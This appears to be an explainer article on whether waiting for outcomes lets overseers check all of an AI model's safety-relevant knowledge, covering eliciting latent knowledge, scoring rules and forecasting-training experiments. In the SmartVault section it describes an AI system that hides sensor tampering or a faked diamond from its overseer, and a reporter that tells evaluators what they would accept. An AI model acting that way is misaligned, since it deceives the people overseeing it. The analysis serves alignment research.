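# Whether later observation can check all of an AI model's safety-relevant knowledge

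## The hopeful argument and the terms it needs

Developers train AI models with feedback. A person or a program scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This works only where someone can tell a good answer from a bad one. Models may come to know things that matter for safety and that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a plan does hidden damage or whether a computer system is still under its owners' control. One natural reply is to wait. On this view, hidden facts have consequences that people will eventually notice, and those consequences will show whether the model was wrong. How much of a model's safety-relevant knowledge can be checked this way is a question in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want.

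In 2020, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a simple example of the difficulty. A model predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. Anyone can check its predictions by waiting for Alice to speak, and correct the model when it is wrong. A model that gets very good at this may well have a detailed representation of what Alice is thinking, because her thoughts explain her words. But nobody can check its answer to "What is Alice thinking?" An overseer can only get at that knowledge indirectly, for instance by asking the model what Alice would say under different conditions.

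Flint (2020), in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, moved the example to astronomy. Flint imagines a civilisation that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. It trains a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and the model then forecasts the positions accurately many days ahead. Flint thinks the model has presumably discovered Newton's laws in some sense, since they are the most compact way to make such forecasts. But nobody can read the laws off its millions or billions of weights. If the civilisation trains the model to explain itself in words, it has no true explanation to compare the answer with, so it can only reward explanations for being short and sounding plausible. One reader objected that people have predicted the positions of stars with models since ancient times, so a good forecaster need not contain Newton's laws. That seems right,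 and it makes the overseers' problem worse, because accurate forecasts then don't even show that the model has the deeper knowledge, let alone what that knowledge is.

### Accessible and inaccessible information

Christiano calls facts like Alice's thoughts *inaccessible*. His definition starts with what makes information accessible, and gives two ways it can be.

A fact can be accessible because overseers can check it themselves, using other accessible facts. They can check a claim about what Alice will do. They can also check, statistically, a claim about what she would do under some condition, but only if they can create that condition in a randomised experiment. Checking comes in degrees, and Christiano's rough bar is whether anyone can test the claim even once during training.

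The other route is what Christiano calls transfer. If the simplest model that gives correct answers about X also gives correct answers about Y, then Y counts as accessible too, even if nobody ever checked Y. For example, a model that forecasts tomorrow by running an accurate physical simulation could run the same simulation for a year, and its year-ahead forecasts might be just as sound. Christiano thought transfer was dicey and said he did not know whether long-range forecasts are accessible. He considered transfer unlikely for Alice's thoughts. A model that predicts her speech already does almost all the computation needed to describe her mind, but it would need extra machinery to turn its internal picture into sentences that people understand, and predicting speech doesn't require that machinery.

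Accessible information is everything overseers can reach by repeatedly applying the two routes, checking and carry-over, until nothing new comes in. A checked fact helps to check another, and a model trained on both may carry over to a third. *Introduction to inaccessible information*, an explainer of Christiano's idea, gives the example of overseers who trust a short-term weather forecaster and extrapolate from it to test a long-term hurricane forecaster. Information that overseers cannot reach by either route is inaccessible, even though a model may know it and use it.

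On the second route, carry-over counts only if the answers are correct, and an overseer who can't check them may have no way to tell whether they are. So a fact can be accessible on this definition even when nobody has good grounds to trust the model's report of it.

Christiano illustrated the distinction with pairs of questions, among them these:

| Easy to check | Hard or impossible to check |
|---|---|
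| What does a person's financial statement show? | How much money does the person really have? |
| Is the patient coughing? | What is happening in the patient's immune system? |
| How will the senators vote? | What alliances and agreements exist in the senate? |
| What appears on the computer screen? | Has someone compromised the computer? |
| Will the machine break tomorrow? | Does a component have damage that is hard to observe? |

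Later observation is more likely to answer some of the questions on the right than others. Hidden damage in a component may end in a breakdown that everybody sees, and cases like this make the argument for waiting appealing. A surprising vote may also expose a secret agreement. But a careful intruder may leave a compromised computer looking normal for as long as anyone uses it.

History also supports the hopeful argument. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a variable *latent* for someone who does not directly observe it and can at most infer it. Their example is Neptune. Astronomers inferred the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and it remained latent for all of them until late September 1846, when Johann Galle found it with a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. Developers can likewise acquire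 better instruments to give better feedback. Friedl and colleagues nonetheless expect that some facts of interest will always remain latent, and they explain what this means for training. Suppose a model answers questions about weather reports that contain temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine. The developers can reward a correct answer about temperature by comparing it with the measurement. They have no measurement of sunshine, so the reward for an answer about it cannot depend directly on whether the sun shone.

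None of this would matter much if people cared only about things they can check. Someone who wanted only a long life, and could check life expectancy, could ask an AI system which actions lead to the longest life and take them. Christiano thinks people also care about what is really happening, not just whether cameras show smiling faces. He thinks they care for its own sake about what goes on in other people's heads, and about events far away in space or time. They also want to reach correct moral conclusions, not just believe they have. He doesn't think judging plans purely by their very long-term results would solve the problem, because people may need long reflection to work out which results they want, and the far future may be too strange to evaluate.

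Christiano also has a practical reason. A company that made every decision by A/B test, trying two versions and keeping the one with the better numbers, would use up every resource it couldn't measure. Its code would become unmaintainable, customers would lose their goodwill, research would stall, and regulators would turn against it. Christiano fears that people who steer only by quantities they can check would lose out in the same way to AI systems that take everything into account. He also thinks AI can help people flourish only if one particular quantity is accessible, whereas an AI system could become dangerous by pursuing any accessible long-term goal that rewards gaining influence.

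Most of the company's hidden costs would eventually come to light, when the engineers quit or the regulator sends a letter, and a defender of waiting relies on this.

### The SmartVault

A harder case comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the Alignment Research Center report that gave the ELK problem its name. An AI system guards a diamond in the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the actuators well enough to stop a clever thief, so the AI system operates them.

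The system's core is a predictor that takes the camera's observations so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the system takes those actions. People judge from predicted footage whether the result is good. A second model learns to predict their judgements, and the system searches many action sequences for one whose predicted footage looks good.

Some of these sequences are simple enough for a person to follow, but many are far too complicated. The complicated ones may include plans that replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, which can look exactly like successful protection on camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. In that sense it knows that the diamond is gone even when the owner doesn't.

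This owner learns nothing about the diamond by waiting for the forecast to come true. The predictor forecast that the camera would show a diamond on its pedestal. When the camera later shows this, the owner has confirmed only a prediction about the footage.

A defender of waiting could answer that the owner should wait longer, since a jeweller will spot the fake when the owner tries to sell it. The owner could also look more closely by installing more sensors in the meantime. Christiano and colleagues consider adding sensors, including many cameras that watch one another, and think it a sensible precaution, but they don't want to depend on it. More sensors may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan, and even if they worked, designers could not have known in advance that they would. Christiano and colleagues also see something dangerous and unstable about a world in which people must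 keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system.

They want to know how the picture came about. If footage shows people living safe and normal lives, the ordinary explanation is that the people are safe and a working camera recorded them. But the same footage could come from a camera pointed at a moving picture, or from actors trained to look happy. The report therefore proposes training a *reporter*, an added part of the model that uses the predictor's calculations to answer plain questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Training may instead produce an *evaluation simulator*, which answers with whatever its evaluator would accept as true.

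### Scoring a forecast

To train a model on outcomes, overseers need a rule that gives each forecast a numerical score based on the outcome. At *resolution*, when an observed outcome settles the prediction, they record 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The *Brier loss* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the recorded value, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 has a loss of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

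Now suppose a model believes that a machine will break tomorrow with probability 0.8. It could report 0.8, or it could exaggerate and report certainty. By its own lights, the expected losses are:

- reporting 0.8: 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16
- reporting 1: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20

Excess caution costs it too, since reporting 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.25. The general formula shows why. If the model believes p and reports q, its expected loss is

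p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The term p(1 − p) comes from real uncertainty, and no choice of report changes it. The term (q − p)² is the added penalty for reporting a probability q that differs from one's belief p, and it is zero only when q equals p.

A scoring rule is *proper* if, as here, reporting one's real probability gives the best expected score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a paper on training language models to reason about their uncertainty, uses the same definition and gives the logarithmic loss as the most familiar example. Some reasonable-looking rules are not proper, such as one that uses the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square. Under that rule, the model that believes the probability is 0.8 would expect to lose 0.32 by reporting 0.8 and only 0.20 by reporting 1, so it would do best to claim a certainty it doesn't have.

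Properness is a valuable but limited guarantee. It concerns expected scores, so a single outcome is little evidence about the quality of a forecast. An event with a probability of 0.8 fails to happen one time in five. Properness also assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome, and it covers only the event that overseers score. In the SmartVault, a proper rule rewards an honest forecast of what the camera will show but gives the model no incentive to say where the diamond is.

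### The argument in four premises

The hopeful reply can now take a form that is precise enough to test:

1. A fact that matters for safety makes a difference that someone will eventually observe.
2. The observation comes in time for overseers to use it.
3. The observation is a true record of what happened, and the model did not arrange it.
4. A model trained on settled predictions also reports honestly on the rest.

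Therefore overseers can elicit all of a model's safety-relevant knowledge by waiting, scoring its predictions against what happened, and training it to predict accurately.

Premise 1 assumes that the crack in the component leads to a broken machine, which the overseer can observe. The section "Facts that are never observed" looks for cases where no such observable result follows. Premise 2 can fail because the outcome is slow or because the harm is final, as discussed in "Outcomes that take years" and "Harm that ends the chance to learn". The SmartVault example already casts doubt on premise 3, and "Predictions a model can make come true" and "Tampered records and changed observers" test it further. "Whether honesty on checked questions carries over to unchecked ones" tests premise 4.

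Much of the argument depends on premise 4. Even if every prediction settles eventually, overseers have to decide today whether to approve a plan whose results nobody has seen, and without premise 4 the other three premises give them only hindsight. A strong enough version of premise 4 could also make up for failures in the others, because overseers who knew that honesty carries over to every question could ask about the facts that never become observable. The conclusion covers *all* of the model's safety-relevant knowledge, so the argument doesn't support it if a premise fails for some facts, though observing outcomes may still be an excellent way to learn about others.

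No single text is the canonical defence of this argument. Its parts turn up in different places, often in work with other aims.

The boldest claim related to premise 1 is the "predictive knowledge hypothesis" of Ring (2021), in *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*. Ring proposes that all knowledge reduces to predictions about an agent's own stream of sensations and actions. For example, to know that your keys are in your pocket is to predict that you will feel them if you reach in. If so, all knowledge would have observable consequences. But Ring says explicitly that these predictions are about what could happen if the agent acted in a certain way, not what will happen. If nobody reaches into the pocket, the prediction is never tested. The sensations also belong to the agent, whereas premise 1 needs a difference that overseers will observe. So premise 1 could be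 false even if the hypothesis is true.

Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, question the hypothesis on different grounds. They compared two predictions of a robotic arm's elbow angle over roughly the next 2.5 seconds. One rose before the angle rose and fell before it fell. The other only tracked the current signal, yet it had the lower error, so judging by error alone would favor the prediction that didn't anticipate the movement. They conclude that accuracy matters but isn't enough to make a prediction knowledge. For overseers, this means a good score on outcomes is weaker evidence of what a model understands than it first appears.

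Work on learning from outcomes offers more practical grounds for optimism. Sutton (2001), in *Verification, The Key to AI*, argued that an AI system can maintain its knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself. But the system does the testing, and an overseer may see none of it. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, want AI agents to learn from "grounded" rewards, which are signals from the environment such as a user's resting heart rate or exam results. They argue that an agent cannot discover strategies an expert fails to appreciate if the expert rates its actions before the consequences are known. They also see a safety benefit, because people could often correct a badly chosen reward by trial and error. In their example, the reward is changed when humans show signs of concern, before paperclip production consumes all of the Earth's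 resources. They add that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment, and that some consequences take time to observe, as in drug trials.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) best sum up the hope in *Future-as-Label* with the phrase "Time creates free supervision". They trained a language model to forecast news events, using a proper scoring rule as the reward, and its forecasts improved. Their claim is about forecasting, where an election or a court ruling settles the question in public and independently of the model. They do not say that the method would bring out everything a model knows. The general approach is now well established, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists observable outcomes in an environment among the recognised sources of reward beyond human evaluation.

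Christiano came close to the hopeful argument in 2020, when he listed possible responses to the problem he had posed. He suggested that models might not build up important inaccessible knowledge, because people can justify most interesting conclusions by deduction or because they have reasonably good checkable stand-ins for what they value. He was sceptical that this would hold over the long term and unsure how soon it would fail. Other responses on the list aim at something like premise 4, such as checking whether models from different points in time give consistent answers, or using today's model to help check its successor. He kept returning to the obstacle that nobody knew how to make training favour a model that reports its beliefs over one that works out which answer will score best. But he called his case informal, and thought there was a reasonable chance that someone would find a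 solution in one of its gaps.

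## How delayed outcomes train a model

The hopeful argument is strongest in forecasting, where researchers have successfully trained models with *delayed feedback*, a signal that arrives only after the predicted event has happened or failed to happen.

### The training loop

Versions differ in detail, but most follow these steps:

1. Researchers pick a date and let the model see only information published by then, such as news articles.
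2. They ask about an event that should settle at some later date. The model reasons and states a probability. It does this several times from scratch, which gives several forecasts of the same event.
3. They store each forecast together with the reasoning that produced it.
4. They wait for resolution and look up the outcome.
5. They score every stored forecast, usually with a proper scoring rule.
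6. They update the model so that the reasoning behind the better-than-average forecasts becomes more likely and the rest less likely.

As an example of the last step, suppose the model's four forecasts of an event are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. If the event happens, their Brier losses are 0.01, 0.09, 0.25 and 0.49, and the average is 0.21. The training signal for each forecast is that average minus the forecast's own loss.

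| Forecast | Signal if the event happens | Signal if it doesn't | Average signal if 70% of such events happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.20 | −0.40 | +0.02 |
| 0.7 | +0.12 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| 0.5 | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| 0.3 | −0.28 | +0.32 | −0.10 |

Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time. A single event pushes the model away from the correct forecast of 0.7, towards 0.9 if the event happens or 0.3 if it doesn't. Over many similar events, these pushes mostly cancel, and training reinforces the forecast of 0.7 the most. The method therefore needs many events.

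Comparing forecasts within a group is the core of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the training algorithm in all the experiments below. Standard GRPO also divides the signals by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that this division can change which probability training favours. In the example, the signals spread more widely when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks them more then. The proof's formula then gives a target of about 0.78 instead of 0.70. The division also made forecasts too extreme in the experiments, though it hardly changed how often the model's top answer was right. A proper scoring rule therefore isn't enough to get honest probabilities, because some ways of updating the model can undo its incentives.

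### Training on the recent past

Most researchers use events that have already happened instead of waiting for new ones. A model's knowledge ends at some date, so it can be trained to predict events after that date, provided it has not seen any later information when it makes the prediction.

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions built from news articles. The forecast dates fell between July 2024 and January 2025, and the outcomes came days to several weeks later. Qwen3-32B made four forecasts per event. A separate language model, which was not trained in the process and never saw the forecasts, read later news and recorded whether each event had happened. The researchers then tested the trained model on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting platform Metaculus.

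| Forecaster | Brier loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Median of seven forecasts by the untrained model | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a model gives a set of events an 80% chance and only 60% of them happen, the gap for those events is 0.20. Always answering 50% gives a Brier loss of 0.25, and the untrained model's loss was barely lower. The trained model's loss was clearly lower, on questions from a source it had not trained on. All four authors work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose platform generated the training data, so they have a stake in the method, but other groups have found similar gains.

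Yes-or-no questions are weak training material because a model that reasons badly still gets about half of them right. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists these easy rewards among the main obstacles to training forecasters, along with noisy outcomes and a shortage of similar events. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore used questions with open answers, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model had to give a name and its probability q that the name was right. The reward was 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one.

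This rule is proper, but a model trained on it alone answered "Unknown", with confidence near zero, in about 40% of cases. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right, reported as 0.1, earns only 0.01 on average, so training barely rewards guessing. Adding a bonus for correct answers cut the share of "Unknown" to about 4%. A well-calibrated model can therefore leave out what it knows with low confidence, which is a problem for anyone trying to draw out everything it knows.

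With the bonus, an 8-billion-parameter model got a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 new questions, though several large models named the right answer more often. The smaller model's calibration also improved on general benchmarks that don't involve predicting the future, all of which have known answers.

Ye and colleagues trained a model to forecast each event on several dates before it settled, so they could use one outcome to score forecasts made with different amounts of evidence. Their 1,028 events came from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real-world events, and yielded 3,965 forecasting tasks. The model also searched for its own evidence. Its Brier loss on new events fell from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.668 when training used only one date per event. These losses sum the squared errors over all possible answers, so they aren't comparable with the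 figures above. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

Giving different models the same articles showed where the improvement came from. The articles the trained model found lowered the loss by 0.011 to 0.016, whichever model read them. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model's loss was about 0.06 lower. So the improvement came mostly from turning evidence into better probabilities, and less from finding better evidence.

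Some of this might be a simple correction for overconfidence. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call for comparing outcome training with a separate calibrator, which adjusts a model's stated probabilities afterwards, using equal data and computing power. Such an adjustment would rarely change which answer the model ranks first, yet in Ye and colleagues' experiment the share of correct top answers rose from 41.6% to 50.5%.

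Results were much weaker on questions that researchers had picked for being undecided. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model on 2,113 Polymarket questions and hid the market price from it. Calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, but the training did not give the model much insight into these events. Its Brier loss was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256 but slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The traders' own prices scored 0.189.

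### Waiting for real

Chandak and colleagues thought waiting for events was too slow for training. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made waiting practical by choosing events that settle within a day. At 20:00 the system gives the model a batch of questions. The model must search the web at least once before answering, and it makes four attempts at each question. At 20:30 the next evening, the system looks up the outcomes, scores each stored attempt and updates the model. Each day the system draws about 2,047 usable questions from 72 websites and keeps 500, chosen to balance subjects and avoid near-duplicates.

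Training a model on events whose outcomes are still unknown prevents the questions from giving away the answers, which is a common problem with past events. More than 40% of the questions Chandak and colleagues selected gave away the answer before editing, and a model trained on unedited questions got worse at forecasting.

Han and colleagues trained three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They then tested each day's version on the same new questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day, while Brier loss and calibration error fell, and the gains extended to most subject areas. A further test used question formats that the models had not met in training, with scores out of 100:

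| Model | Before training | After eight days |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 13.57 | 34.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.00 | 43.72 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 54.96 | 52.08 |

This table is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers one day and relatively easy questions. The model that started at zero had mostly failed to follow the required answer format, so much of its gain may come from learning the format. The model that started best got slightly worse. The day-by-day comparison is better evidence that feedback with a real delay can train a model.

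### How good AI forecasters have become

Several AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, at least on the questions that researchers have scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found the leading systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The institute warned that the comparison relied on extrapolation because the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, made the same objection more sharply in *Not So Fast*, calling the human baseline frozen.

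A newer comparison avoids this problem because people and machines forecast in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. Professionals still took the top four individual places in the newer comparison.

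These results show that AI systems hold a lot of knowledge that outcomes can test, but not that training on outcomes produced it. The leading system on ForecastBench, for example, searches for up-to-date material and combines forecasts from several models. Gains in general ability and better search could account for much of the progress.

### Why an outcome teaches more than a judge

Overseers could score forecasts without waiting for outcomes by asking a person or another model to evaluate the reasoning, but the evaluator has the same information as the forecaster. Suppose many news articles misread an earlier court case, and a model relies on that misreading to predict that a court will uphold a law. An evaluator who has read those articles may find the argument convincing and reward it. If the model is scored on the outcome instead, it loses points when the court strikes down the law.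 Turtel and colleagues' main argument for scoring forecasts this way is that outcomes bring in evidence that neither the forecaster nor the evaluator had.

Outcomes also make supervision much easier. Anyone can read the report of a ruling, even without the skill to forecast it. When Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the source news article for each of their training questions, it answered 95% correctly. A fairly weak model that is given the result can therefore grade a far stronger model's predictions. This is probably the approach's most attractive feature for overseers who expect AI systems to surpass them.

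The advantage depends on the later information being accurate, because training rewards the model for predicting the recorded outcome. Turtel and colleagues expect mistakes in the record to act as noise, since the model that decides how the questions resolved never sees the forecasts. That is reasonable for random mistakes, but if later news reports err in a predictable direction, the model gets the best expected score by forecasting what will be reported rather than what will happen.

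### Which questions get settled

In all of these experiments, the researchers kept only questions whose outcomes they could look up, so the training data was not a random sample of things worth knowing.

Chandak and colleagues generated 744,963 candidate questions from 248,321 news articles, and 52,183 of them, or 7%, reached the training set. That figure understates the share of questions that can be settled, because many candidates were dropped for other reasons: the researchers kept at most one question per article and excluded questions with numerical answers. But a checking model had already rejected 60% of the candidates as invalid, most often because the article didn't settle the question unambiguously, even though another model had written each question from an article that was supposed to contain the answer.

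Turtel and colleagues discarded every event whose outcome their separate model couldn't settle with high confidence. Afifi and colleagues used only questions with at least $5,000 of trading and set their forecast dates 7 to 90 days before the outcome. In FutureWorld, Han and colleagues used only questions that publicly accessible evidence could settle. They also filtered out sensitive or harmful topics, which may include some of the things overseers would most like to ask about. Even then, they couldn't retrieve an outcome on schedule for 35.65% of the questions. Waiting one more evening would have cut that to 20%, but they discarded the questions with late outcomes and left longer delays to future work.

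Tests of forecasting skill also favour questions that settle soon. All 297 questions that Metaculus scored in its spring 2026 tournament were about events that settled between January and May. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the benchmark's settled questions skew towards short horizons and standard data series. The company also found in trials that AI models struggled to write clear questions on complex topics, and sometimes assumed data that didn't exist. Overseers would need to write such questions before they could score any answers.

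Researchers also assume that the forecast does not affect the event. This is plausible for an election when nobody acts on the forecast, but overseers will often ask about plans that the model itself helps to carry out.

| What the researchers selected for | A forecasting question | A question for overseers |
|---|---|---|
| A public outcome | Who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister? | Is an intruder quietly reading the company's files? |
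| An unambiguous answer | Will the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April be 84–85°F? | Does this plan treat the people it affects fairly? |
| Quick resolution | What will a certain type of hog cost tomorrow? | Will this design still be safe in thirty years? |
| No influence by the model | Will the US president hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June? | Will the project succeed if the model runs it? |

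Many useful oversight questions fit the first three descriptions, such as whether a software update will crash a server this week. An overseer could train a model on thousands of such cases, much as Han and colleagues did. This method gives no score to the harder questions in the right-hand column, and leaving them out can distort the answers to questions that look similar.

Suppose overseers ask a model how likely each of 100 software updates is to hide a serious flaw. An audit clears 60 of them and finds flaws in 10. The other 30 stay unsettled, and 15 of those are flawed. Overall, 25% of the updates are flawed, but among the settled cases the rate is only about 14% (10 of 70). If the model can't tell the updates apart, a proper scoring rule applied to the settled cases rewards it most for answering 14%. Training on more data of the same kind would only reinforce that answer.

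## Outcomes that take years

Some of the 30 unsettled software updates in that example may only need more time. A flaw that nobody finds this year may crash a server in five years, which would settle that case. If people will eventually observe a fact and the delay does no harm in itself, overseers can wait for the outcome, extrapolate from the model's record over shorter horizons, or train on an early proxy for the outcome.

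### Waiting

Overseers can get plenty of feedback even when each question takes years to settle. If they ask 500 questions every day and each takes five years, they get 500 outcomes a day from the sixth year on. But the forecasts they can then score all come from a five-year-old model, which developers will have replaced many times. Overseers can't simply ask its successor the old questions, because the successor has probably read about what happened.

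To use five-year outcomes the way researchers used the recent past, developers would need a model trained on nothing written in the past five years. They could train one on older text, but it would have no information about recent technology, including the AI systems that overseers most want to ask about.

The faster models change, the more outdated the feedback is. The evaluation nonprofit METR studied the pace of improvement at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise it. Scores on Anthropic's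 version of a general capability index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models.

At twice the earlier pace, a five-year wait brings as much change as ten years used to. At 1.4 times the earlier pace, it brings seven years' worth, and at 3 times, fifteen. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the acceleration could compound, which would make these figures too low. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

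The estimate is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Still, every version of the estimate implies a speedup, and when models change faster, feedback with a fixed delay goes out of date sooner.

Slow feedback also affects what developers can train models to do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.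 This is probably more because a good evaluation is hard to define than because of delay, since the staff could judge the designs without waiting years.

Overseers who wait until a forecast's date may still be unable to score it. In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser searched for past forecasting exercises with horizons of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them. One forecast from 1964 expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. Whether it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A much more precise forecast from 1967 said the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. But the two sources that could settle it disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15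 and over. Overseers can write clearer questions and plan their record-keeping, but they can't phrase questions in terms that don't exist yet.

### From short horizons to long ones

Overseers who can't wait could train and test a model on forecasts that settle soon, then trust its forecasts for later dates. Afifi and colleagues trained on questions that settled within 90 days, and a five-year forecast covers a period about twenty times as long. Christiano called carry-over from a day to a year "dicey". In a 2021 post on the low-stakes setting, where no small number of decisions matters much, he called relying on incentives for very long-term predictions "basically a dead end", though he made the remark in passing and did not argue for it there.

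Slow risks show why a good short-term record can mislead. If an event has the same probability f every year, and the years are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

Suppose a type of valve has a 1% chance of failing each year. One model estimates this chance correctly, and another estimates it at 2%.

| | Correct model | Mistaken model |
|---|---|---|
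| Forecast for one year | 1% | 2% |
| Forecast for 25 years | 22% | 40% |
| Added Brier loss over one year | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Added Brier loss over 25 years | 0 | about 0.03 |

The mistake causes about 300 times as much loss at the long horizon. Overseers would have to watch more than a thousand valves for a year to tell the two models apart reliably. Comparing each model's forecasts across horizons wouldn't help either, because each model's forecasts are consistent with one another. Consistency checks do catch cruder errors, such as giving a valve a lower chance of failing within 25 years than within five.

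The example also understates the difficulty, because it assumes that the risk stays the same. If a valve corrodes for 20 years before it fails, a one-year test during that time contains no failures to learn from. The model may still have knowledge of the corrosion, but that knowledge doesn't affect its short-term score.

Most of the evidence on how accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead comes from human forecasters. Questions in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, mostly settled within one to six months. Muehlhauser reports that ordinary participants did roughly as well as chance on forecasts made about 375 days before a question closed. Superforecasters did much better, and were about as accurate as they were 125 days before closing.

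*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for much longer horizons. It scores forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, in which forecasters gave the probability that various countries would openly declare themselves nuclear powers, or that borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022.

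| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Changes within 25 years | 5 of 42 questions | 9 of 40 questions |
| Specialists' average Brier loss | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-specialists' average Brier loss | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Added loss per extra year of horizon | 0.002 | 0.005 |

Moving from a 5-year to a 25-year horizon added about 0.04 to the loss on nuclear weapons and 0.10 on borders. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, measures how well forecasters separated events that happened from events that didn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Specialists' 25-year nuclear forecasts scored 0.97, while even the 5-year border forecasts scored only 0.86.

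So forecasting 25 years ahead isn't hopeless. But the researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero.

Tetlock and colleagues also found that accuracy fell faster on borders, the subject where expertise gave no advantage even on shorter-range forecasts. If accuracy generally fell faster on subjects where expertise gave no short-range advantage, overseers could use short-range results to decide which long-range forecasts to trust. Two subjects are far too few to establish such a rule, and more evidence of this kind takes decades to collect.

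### Early substitutes

Medical researchers face the same delay when they test treatments. A trial that measures strokes or deaths may take years, so researchers often use a *surrogate endpoint*, an earlier result that stands in for the one patients care about. Blood pressure is a good example, because lowering it has reduced strokes in trials of many different drugs. Overseers could likewise reward a model's maintenance plan for a low number of defects in its first year, instead of waiting thirty years to see whether the bridge is still safe.

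The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the classic warning about this approach. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. A portable heart monitor could show within days whether a drug was suppressing them, whereas deaths took much longer to count.

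In the late 1980s, the trial's investigators tested whether suppression saved lives. They first tried the drugs on each patient to find one that suppressed the extra beats, then randomly assigned the patients who had responded to continue the drug or take a placebo. By the early measure, the treatment had already worked in everyone who stayed on it. The investigators reported the deaths for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991, after an average follow-up of ten months.

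| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

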